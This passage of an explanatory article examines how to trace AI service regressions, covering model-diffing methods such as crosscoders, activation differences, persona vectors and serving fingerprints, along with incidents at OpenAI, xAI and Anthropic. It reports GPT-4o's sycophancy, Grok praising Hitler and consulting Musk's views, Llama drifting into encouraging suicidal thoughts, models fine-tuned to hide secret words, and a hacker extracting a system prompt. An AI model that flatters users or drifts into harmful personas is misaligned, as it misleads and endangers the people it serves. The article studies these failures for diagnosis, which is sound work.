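so about one run in 20 would miss 77% by six points or more. Real runs vary somewhat less, because a model gets the easiest questions right every time and the hardest ones wrong.

Artificial Analysis runs each test several times on the host and on its own reference, and treats the host as matching the reference unless the difference exceeds the combined 95% margin of error.

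A service can have a regression for some users even when its average score stays within the normal spread. When Anthropic's router sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, even a total failure of those requests would have lowered an 80% success rate by only 0.64 percentage points, far too little to stand out in a benchmark of a few hundred questions. The few users whose whole sessions went to those servers would still have had a regression.

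## Which of these failures can internal model diffing show?

An average score can stay flat while a few users get consistently bad answers, so investigators may want to look inside the model. Internal model diffing does this by comparing the weights or activations of two versions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) defines model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which companies use to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic did not blame further training for any of their failures, so a method for studying its effects may reveal little about them.

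### Three ways to compare two models

The simplest method subtracts one weight file from the other:

$$\Delta w = w_B - w_A$$

If subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives only zeros, the weight files are identical. Comparing checksums, short strings computed from each file, gives the same answer faster. If the weights differ, the subtraction gives up to billions of unlabelled numbers. Their size is a poor guide to what changed, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals.

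The second method runs both models on the same text $x$ and subtracts their activations at each layer $\ell$ and token position $p$:

$$\delta_{\ell,p}(x) = h_{\ell,p}(x; w_B) - h_{\ell,p}(x; w_A)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that a layer passes on for one token. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have an odd trait, such as giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. They averaged the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. To turn the average into words, they inserted it into a short prompt and noted which tokens the model predicted. For the financial model, these included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with money.

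An AI agent then received these activation results and could also send each pair of models five prompts. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. But broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace, so the method works best on models with one narrow peculiarity.

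The third method is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A single activation rarely stands for one concept, so researchers train a small extra network to break activations down into features, directions that often match something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions. A crosscoder builds one dictionary of features for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same token and computes one strength for each feature $j$:

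$$g_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^A \cdot h^A(x) + e_j^B \cdot h^B(x) + b_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from these shared strengths, using separate directions $d_j$ for each model:

$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A \qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty, $\sum_j g_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$, which keeps only a few features active at a time. If only model B uses a concept, the direction for model A has nothing to rebuild and shrinks towards zero. The relative lengths of the two directions therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to:

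$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert - \lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert, \lVert d_j^A\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A score near 1 means a feature is found only in B, a score near 0 means it is found only in A, and a score around 0.5 means it is found in both. For example, a feature whose direction has length 2 in B and 0.1 in A scores 0.975.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of these. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

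Some of the exclusive features are also false. Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can push a direction to zero in a model that uses the concept a little. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features active. This produced far fewer false exclusive features. One of the remaining features responds to questions about the model's own feelings, and was more than three times as strong for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request.

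To test whether the features mattered, the researchers took the 3,176 with the highest scores, added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap in next-token predictions over the start of a reply, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. Adding every feature in the dictionary, including the shared ones, closed 78%, but only 59% over whole replies. The comparison also found that 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the template markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which shows how much a chat model's behaviour depends on the template. That may be why a host that omits one marker, as vLLM did with Kimi K2, can do so much damage.

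*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 100 million matched pairs of activations. The two models still have to process the same text.

### Equal weights and equal text give a difference of zero

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the activation difference in a more general form, in which the text can change as well as the weights. At a given layer and position,

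$$\Delta h = h(x_B; w_B) - h(x_A; w_A)$$

Standard model diffing sets $x_A = x_B$, so any difference must come from the weights. If the weights are also equal, both terms are the same calculation and $\Delta h$ is zero at every layer and position for any text. Testing more texts or using a better tool to interpret the difference doesn't help.

The same study measures how far fine-tuning shifts a model's activations. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 is about the typical difference between activations on two unrelated neutral prompts. In models lightly fine-tuned to hide a secret word, the median shift was 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts, depending on the model family, and reached 0.72 on prompts about the hidden word. If xAI's account is right, comparing the weights of the Grok bot that praised Hitler on July 8 with those of the day before would have given a shift of exactly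 0.

A crosscoder does no better, and it can report differences between identical models. Every feature should score 0.5 when the two models are the same. Suppose a feature has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. If the crosscoder splits it into two features, one exclusive to each model, the penalty is still 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and the reconstructed activations are the same. The original training loss therefore doesn't favor the correct description, so the crosscoder could report exclusive features in two copies of one file. Minder and colleagues found such matching pairs in their Gemma comparison. BatchTopK discourages them because it limits the number of active features, and a split feature uses two.

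In the formula answer = $f(w, c, n, s)$, the standard comparison varies $w$ and holds the rest fixed. Researchers run both models on the same existing text, normally on the same set of machines, and read their activations. Because the text already exists, no sampler is involved. This comparison therefore cannot show a fault in $c$, $n$ or $s$. Researchers can, however, use the same subtraction with the weights fixed and something else varied.

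### One model under two system prompts

To study a changed instruction, one can run the unchanged model on the same user message $u$ under both prompts:

$$\Delta h(u) = h(\text{new prompt} + u; w) - h(\text{old prompt} + u; w)$$

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations are identical up to the first edited token and can differ from there on. If the new prompt is longer, the user's words also move to later positions. The comparison therefore has to match activations by word instead of by position, or average them over the whole reply.

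Researchers already use this kind of subtraction to find persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) did it for seven traits relevant to teaching. For each trait, it used five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair written to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The same model answered 20 questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations.

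Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, worked on a larger scale with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a trickster, and collected 1,200 replies from each model for every character. They subtracted the average activation of the characters from that of the model's ordinary assistant persona. The resulting direction measures how far a model has moved from its default. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

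In Llama, the traits least like the default assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. xAI instructed Grok to show similar traits, so comparing the model's activations under its prompts from before and after the July update would probably have shown a clear shift along such a direction. The shift would be smaller because Grok's ordinary persona was already irreverent. Nobody outside xAI could have tested this, because it requires the bot's weights and its real prompt.

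The direction can also show change within a conversation. In a case Lu and colleagues describe, Llama drifted away from the assistant end over several turns with a simulated user in distress, until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The system prompt and weights stayed the same. Someone checking a reply bot would therefore have to measure long, hostile threads as well as single questions.

Differences in activations between two prompts need careful interpretation because wording alone can cause them. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B the same emotional messages with and without a short system prompt that made it a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They broke the activations into features and discarded those that were rare, that didn't distinguish between the settings, or that disappeared when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond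 as". In the middle layer, 225 of 31,357 features survived. Many of these affected tone or introduced a subject, such as animals or teaching. They confirmed the effects by strengthening and weakening each feature and having another language model compare the resulting text, and they also checked manually.

There is also direct evidence that differences between one model's activations on two inputs carry meaning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of single words, in the style of king − man + woman, and used a tool that translates an activation into a sentence. When they measured at the word itself, 80 to 87% of the sentences named the right fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. The tool was trained only on single activations from one model, which limits it when fine-tuning has changed the model heavily, but a comparison of two prompts uses the same model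 the tool was trained on.

This makes it likely that internal model diffing would clearly show a large change of persona. A smaller edit would be harder to see, because adding Claude Code's word limits to an already long prompt changes much less than telling a model that it is a ghost, and even the persona studies averaged over hundreds of replies to get a clean direction.

### One input on two serving stacks

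A faulty numerical routine is easier to test for, because the text can stay the same and only the machine has to change. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a test for customers who want to know whether a host is running a model correctly. The host saves a short fingerprint of the activations for each token, made by multiplying them by a random matrix $P$ that both sides know. A trusted machine then processes the same text and computes the distance between the two fingerprints:

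$$d = \lVert P h_{\text{host}} - P h_{\text{trusted}} \rVert$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so between 2 and 32 numbers per token can stand in for several thousand.

The distance is never exactly zero, because rounding differs from machine to machine. Karvonen and colleagues therefore first measured it on correct set-ups with different GPUs, numbers of chips and inference engines, then looked for faults that exceeded this normal range. A handful of tokens, two in the best case, was enough to identify a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B almost perfectly. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took about four. Detecting a milder change, storing the model's cache in 8 bits, took 16 to 20 tokens on that model. A kernel bad enough to turn ChatGPT's answers into gibberish would presumably have stood out much more, if the error was in the calculation of the logits.

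The normal range depends partly on which correct implementations the baseline includes. In a related test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face library differed from vLLM by about as much as the 8-bit cache did, although Hugging Face and vLLM were both correct implementations. The main baseline therefore excluded Hugging Face, because including it would have made the test less sensitive to real faults.

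The fingerprints can't show a fault in the sampler. Suppose a sampler drops "mat" by mistake and writes "The cat sat on the floor". When the trusted machine processes that sentence, as the host did, its activations match the host's for every word. The match shows only that the model's calculations are right for this text, not that the sampler should have picked "floor". If each machine writes its own continuation instead, the activations will differ after the first different word, but the problem will already be visible in the text.

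Karvonen and colleagues test the sampler separately. The trusted machine repeats each random draw with the same seed and compares the resulting token with the host's. On correctly configured servers, more than 98% of tokens matched. They then simulated a fault in which the sampler ignored the logits 1% of the time and picked at random from the 32 most likely tokens. The test detected this fault reliably on Llama 3.1 8B, but needed a different way of combining the scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test compares answers rather than internals, because it starts from the tokens the user receives.

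### The incidents against the methods

The table applies five comparisons to the nine faults. The first two columns are standard model diffing, which compares both versions on one trusted machine and, for activations, on the same text. The third runs one model on the exact text the product sent before the change and the exact text it sent afterward. The fourth sends identical tokens to the live servers and a trusted machine and compares the raw scores before sampling. The fifth sends the service the same questions before and during the fault.

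| Incident | Weights | Activations, same tokens | Activations, production prompts | Logits, production hardware | Live answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | No | No | No | Undecided | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | No for July 7, undecided for July 4 | As for weights | Yes | No | Yes, in hostile threads |
| Claude: wrong servers | Undecided | Undecided | No | Probably | With many samples |
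| Claude: corrupted tokens | No | No | No | Yes, when the fault occurs | With many samples |
| Claude: faulty top-k | No | No | No | No | With many samples |
| Claude Code: lower effort | No | No | Undecided | No | Yes, on hard tasks |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | No | No | Yes | No | Only in resumed sessions |
| Claude Code: word limits | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The "No" entries in the first two columns depend on the companies' accounts, since outsiders can't inspect the weights. For the Claude Code faults, Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected, and InfoQ reports that the weights were unaffected too. Grok's July entry is split because nobody outside xAI knows what the improvement announced on July 4 consisted of. Comparing the weights from late June and July 8 might show a difference, but that difference might or might not have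 contributed to the failure.

Whether internal model diffing could have shown the ChatGPT failure depends on which routine was at fault, and OpenAI left that unclear. If the faulty kernels computed the logits, comparing logits on the affected GPUs would have exposed the error. Comparing activations across machines would have too, unless the error came only in the last step. If the kernels belonged to the sampler, neither comparison would have shown a difference.

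The misrouted Claude requests are the one case where different weights may have been involved. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the long-context servers ran a differently trained model. This is a reader's guess without evidence, and an operator can also extend the context window without new weights. If Kellogg is right, standard diffing would work, but only between the two groups of servers. Comparing Sonnet 4's ordinary weights before and after August 5 would still show no difference. Either way, the logits for a short request probably differed between the groups, because something on the long-context servers made the answers worse.

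The corrupted tokens had the wrong probabilities before sampling, so a comparison on the affected TPUs would have caught the fault, although it might have needed the final probabilities if the error arose after the raw logits. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the Thai characters to the top-k bug, but Anthropic describes two separate faults. The top-k bug left the logits correct and dropped the most likely token afterwards, so it gets a "No" in every column except the last.

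What model diffing can show about lower effort depends on how the server applies the setting, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the server turns it into words or a special token in the model's context, the activations will differ from the start. If the setting only limits how long the model may think, they will differ only once the thinking differs.

In the last column, ChatGPT's gibberish and Grok's remarks about South Africa were noticeable without careful measurement. Detecting the other failures depends on choosing the right test. In Claude Code, the missing reasoning had no effect until a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test would have to include that delay. The word limits shortened replies immediately but reduced coding scores in only one evaluation.

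### What diffing was built to do

Model diffing was meant to find what training changed in a model, not to find serving faults. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to code review, in which programmers read the lines that changed instead of the whole program. Someone checking a new model for safety could likewise concentrate on what differs from a version already in use. This is necessary because training alters billions of numbers without producing a description of what they now do. If training makes a model love cats or give reckless financial advice, researchers have to work out how by examining the model's internals.

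When a system prompt changes, an engineer needs both versions of the text to run the activation comparison, and a text diff of the two would show the edit in seconds. xAI could have found the eleven retired lines this way. Outsiders who compared activations on the public prompt would have found a real difference caused by the weekend's edit but missed those lines. Similarly, a log of what the Claude Code harness sent would show that a block of reasoning was missing.

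Comparing two system prompts side by side doesn't show how the change affects the model's behaviour. xAI and Anthropic used ablation to find that out, but ablation is slow and finds only the behaviour that the tests provoke. Activations might help, since they can carry information about behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in an answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered many of the hidden words from activations at token positions before the user's message, without the fine-tuned model writing anything.

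It is still disputed whether comparing models' internals works better than a good comparison of their answers. In the same study, an agent using averaged activation differences scored 3.55 out of 5 at describing what three misbehaving models had learned. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, but it had just five prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger way to compare answers, in which a language model describes how two models behave differently. It did about as well as a method based on internal features, and the differences it found were typically more abstract. Both studies compared different models, so neither establishes which approach works better for two prompts on one model.

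Comparing activations is probably most useful where an operator changes prompts often and the bad behaviour is rare. Training a crosscoder for each edit would be far too expensive, but an operator who has already found a direction such as the Assistant Axis can use a modest set of test conversations to measure how far a new prompt shifts activations along it. A large shift would be a reason to test more before release, but a small one wouldn't prove that the prompt is safe. Customers can't run this check on Claude, ChatGPT or the Grok bot, because the activations stay on the companies' servers.

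## How can one tell the cause when weights and serving change together?

The comparisons so far depend on changing one part of the system at a time, but companies often release new weights, instructions and serving settings together. They also use prompts to correct faults that training caused, because a prompt is quicker to change than a model. A successful prompt fix therefore doesn't prove that the prompt caused the fault.

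### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users found that it praised nearly anything they wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI mainly blames training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

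Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer two points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by a point, but adding both puts it behind by a point.

The system prompt may have contributed too. OpenAI edited it late on Sunday, April 27, and said the edit quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. After the prompt edit, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing the prompt. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* compares the versions from before and after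 the edit. The earlier one told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", much like one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts of July 8 that year.

Over those days, the public used several combinations of weights and prompt:

| Period (2025) | Weights | System prompt | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Old | Unclear | Noticeably less |
| April 25 to 27 | New | Launch version | Severe |
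| April 28, during the rollback | Partly new | Edited | Reduced |
| After the rollback | Old | Probably the edited version | More balanced answers |

No row in the table clearly combines the old weights with the launch prompt. If the line about tone was already in the prompt before April 24, the old weights had run with it without causing an outcry, and the new weights deserve most of the blame. If the line arrived with the update, the prompt may have caused much of the trouble. The two extracted prompts don't show when the line was added, because both date from after the launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both training techniques and system prompts.

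OpenAI also found that a user's saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. Memories are part of the context, so two people using the same weights and system prompt could get different amounts of flattery.

### Goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI came closer to separating the effects of weights and prompt when it investigated its models' growing habit of using creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4.

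At first, a prompt seemed to be causing ChatGPT's goblin mentions. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, one of which, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all others. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, the mentions became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

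But the training had also changed the weights. OpenAI compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with the prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which showed that the habit had spread to answers written without the prompt.

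OpenAI says it later reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Retraining a model without the reward and counting its mentions of goblins would have been a stricter test, but OpenAI reports no such run.

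OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without any instruction line containing the word "goblins", which lets users compare the same weights with and without the instruction. If the mentions return when the line is removed, the habit is in the weights and the prompt was hiding it.

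### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long reply with a comparison table.

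Neither the system prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and xAI later gave much the same explanation. But the prompt may still have contributed. It included instructions to look for sources representing all sides when a controversial question required a search, and to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. Plausibly, these lines encouraged Grok to search and the weights led it to choose Musk. Running Grok 4 without the lines would test this, but xAI has published no such comparison.

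The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that on July 13 xAI added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI's statement that day mentioned only prompt changes. A separate new line instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and Willison noted that xAI soon had to add "even when asked" to it.

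A prompt fix of this kind works only where the prompt is present. If the habit is still in the weights, it can come back whenever a new product uses the model with different instructions.

### A router that chooses the weights

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router began choosing a fast model or a slower reasoning model to answer each question. The routers discussed earlier mostly choose between machines that run the same weights. This one also chooses $w$, so a user can get different weights from one message to the next even if OpenAI has updated neither model.

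Suppose the fast model solves 50% of hard questions and the reasoning model 80%. If the router sends 90% of hard questions to the reasoning model, ChatGPT solves 77% of them. If a fault cuts that share to 40%, ChatGPT solves 62%. Both weight files have the same checksums as before, and comparing each model with its earlier version shows no difference. Comparing the two models with each other would show many differences, but those existed before the fault. The fault changed the share of questions each model gets, and only the router's records or a test that forces the choice of model would reveal that.

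A single model can also vary how long it thinks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes GPT-5-Codex as adjusting its effort to the task's complexity. A quick, shallow answer may therefore come from the wrong model, from a server setting, or from the right model setting its effort too low.

### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

In late June 2026 a Codex user, vguptaa45, in *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, complained that GPT-5.5 stopped thinking after exactly 516 tokens unusually often. The user had examined the token counts of 390,195 responses from 865 sessions, and 3,363 of them had stopped at exactly that number. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) gives the rates:

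| Model | Rate of stopping at exactly 516 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% |

The percentages probably count only responses that reached 516 tokens or more. The 3,363 cases are 0.9% of all 390,195 responses. If 44% of all GPT-5.5's responses had stopped at 516 tokens, the model could have written at most about 7,600 of those responses, which seems too few.

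The pattern matters because it coincided with wrong answers when another user, nsingh2, gave the model one hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at exactly 516 tokens were all wrong, and the six that used between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens were all right. If the length of the thinking had nothing to do with success, the four wrong answers would coincide with the four short attempts only once in 210 times. This is good evidence that short thinking went with failure, though it comes from only one problem.

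There are smaller clusters at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens. The three numbers are 518 apart, which could mean that something works in blocks of 512 tokens and adds a few tokens to each. Several explanations fit:

| Possible cause | Part of the formula | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The server cuts thinking off at fixed lengths | $s$ | Run the same weights with the limit removed |
| Training taught the model to stop at those lengths | $w$ | Run the same weights on a separate, plain serving stack |
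| A router gives apparently easy tasks a smaller allowance | $s$, or $w$ if it also changes the model | Force the allowance and the model |
| The counter reports rounded lengths | None | Compare the count with the hidden reasoning |

Rounding alone can't easily explain nsingh2's results, because the short attempts failed and the long ones succeeded. The exact lengths make a server limit seem more likely than a learned habit, which would normally produce a spread of lengths. But OpenAI could have trained the model with fixed allowances, and the model could have learned to stop at them.

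Users found that adding "THIS IS HARD" to a request restored the longer reasoning. A model that sets its own reasoning length would probably respond to the same words, so *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* is wrong to treat this as proof that a budget system had misjudged the task. The user who filed the complaint did not claim that the data proved hidden truncation. As of July 9, 2026, OpenAI had not published an explanation.

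### Why logs can't separate the causes

A log records only the combinations of weights, instructions and server settings that ran. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in Codex changes the weights, the instructions that Codex keeps for each model, and perhaps the server settings. A count by model name therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

The monthly figures have the same weakness. The share of stops at 516 rose from 4.25% in April to 53.30% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, so May was the first full month with the new model, and the jump may mostly reflect users switching models. June's fall could come from a repair at OpenAI or from easier tasks. People may also have saved their hardest problems for the newest model.

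More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose a coding assistant solves 70% of its tasks before an update and 50% after it, and the update contained both new weights and a new prompt. Then the log gives one equation with three unknowns:

$$\text{prompt effect} + \text{weights effect} + \text{effect of combining them} = 20 \text{ points}$$

Nothing in the log favours one solution over another. A million records would only measure the 20 more precisely.

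In the 2025 Codex investigation, Tibo and his team could tell causes apart because they varied machines, program versions and prompts separately. They also moved OpenAI's employees onto the setup customers used, so the company would see the same faults.

### Crossing old and new

The remedy is to run the combinations that the release skipped. With two versions of the weights and two of the prompt, there are four. Continuing the invented example, suppose the pass rates are these:

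| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 70% | 60% |
| **New weights** | 68% | 50% |

With the old weights, the new prompt costs 10 points. With the old prompt, the new weights cost 2. If the two effects simply added up, the full update would score 58%. It scores 50%, so 8 points of the loss come only from the combination:

$$(70 - 50) - (70 - 60) - (70 - 68) = 20 - 10 - 2 = 8$$

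A new prompt and a new model can cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a team might test the new prompt on the old model and the new model under the old prompt, and find losses that add up to 12 points. Making both changes could still cause a loss of 20 points.

An interaction also makes blame depend on the order of repair. Restoring the old prompt first raises the score from 50% to 68%, which suggests that the prompt caused 18 of the 20 lost points. Restoring the old weights first raises it to 60%, which suggests that the weights caused 10. Both measurements are correct, but they both include the same 8 points, which either repair would recover. Averaging over the two orders gives the prompt 14 points and the weights 6, which is a reasonable way to divide the blame. The table is more useful for deciding what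 to repair first, because it shows that restoring the prompt recovers most of the loss.

A quick prompt fix can also mislead. At 68%, the product looks nearly as good as it did before the update, so the company may stop investigating. But the new weights are still in place, and another prompt like the bad one could lower the score by 18 points again.

Interactions are likely when a fault in one part causes harm only because of how another part responds to it. In the Codex constrained-sampling bug, for example, the sampler supplied token sequences unlike those the model had seen in training, and the model responded by switching languages. A model trained on such sequences might have continued in English.

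For rare behaviours, whether the weights and the prompt seem to interact depends on whether one measures changes in percentage points or in proportion. Suppose training raises the rate of goblin mentions from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The rise in points is 100 times larger under the prompt, which looks like a strong interaction, but both rates tripled, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. OpenAI reported proportions, which suit the question of whether a habit has spread. Estimating how many users will see a goblin mention requires the change in points. The choice hardly matters in the coding example, because adding the two losses and combining them proportionally both predict a score of about 58%.

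The test needs many more tasks than people might expect. With 100 separate tasks in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.24 + 0.218 + 0.25}{100}} \approx 9.6 \text{ points}$$

where each number on top is a pass rate multiplied by its failure rate. That is more than the 8 points the test is looking for. About 1,100 tasks per cell bring the error down to 2.9 points, enough to detect the interaction roughly four times in five. Even then, the 2 points lost to the new weights alone would be about as large as their own margin of random error. Using the same tasks in every cell helps, because some tasks are easy or hard for every version.

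All four cells should run in the same period and on the same kind of machine, or a change in the serving stack could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. If the numerical routines and the sampler might also be responsible, testing two versions of each of the four parts takes 16 combinations. It takes fewer runs to first cross the weights with everything else as a single bundle, and to split the bundle only if it affects the results.

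Some combinations of weights, prompt and server settings may be hard to test. A new prompt can refer to tools that the old model never learned to use, so a poor score for that pair might come from the mismatch and not the prompt's wording. Customers can test even fewer combinations. They can send GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks with the same instructions in the same week, which removes the differences in dates and workload from the 516-token comparison. Any differences in the server settings that OpenAI ties to each model would remain, and only OpenAI could run GPT-5.5's weights with GPT-5.4's settings.

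## Why did testing before release miss these changes?

Most of the failures got through testing because what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI tested differed from what they served. All three companies test their products before release and can run any combination of weights, instructions and server settings, but a release test usually runs one version of each part of the formula answer = $f(w, c, n, s)$. The live service runs many versions at once, and engineers keep changing them after the test.

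| Incident | What the company had tested | What users received |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | The reviewed system prompt | A prompt that someone had edited without review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably the bot without the retired lines | The bot with eleven retired lines added |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Benchmark tasks, apparently not sent along every live route | Some answers from the wrong servers or from faulty TPU code |
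| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Mostly builds in which the bug did not appear | Public builds, some of which had the bug |
| Claude Code, word limits | The new prompt on a limited set of evaluations | The new prompt on every kind of coding work |

The table leaves out two failures. OpenAI never described its tests for the change that broke ChatGPT in February 2024, but tests on other machines would miss a fault that appears only in certain GPU configurations. Anthropic did test Claude Code's lower reasoning effort. It measured a slight loss at medium effort and judged the shorter waits worth it, although InfoQ writes that Anthropic's internal evaluations caught none of the three changes of 2026. Anthropic misjudged what users would accept, and more tests of the same kind would not have corrected that.

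### Why Claude's scores looked normal in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a corrupted token breaks one program in ten, but Claude, working as an agent, runs its code and fixes nine in ten of the broken programs. A benchmark that scores only the finished work would fall by one percentage point, while someone copying code from a chat where Claude hasn't run it would get a broken program one time in ten.

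Where the tests ran also mattered. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations, but after the incident it promised to run them continuously on its "true production systems" to catch errors like the misrouting. This suggests that earlier test requests had not always gone through the same router as customers' requests. A test sent directly to an ordinary Sonnet 4 server could not reveal that the router was sending some requests to long-context servers by mistake.

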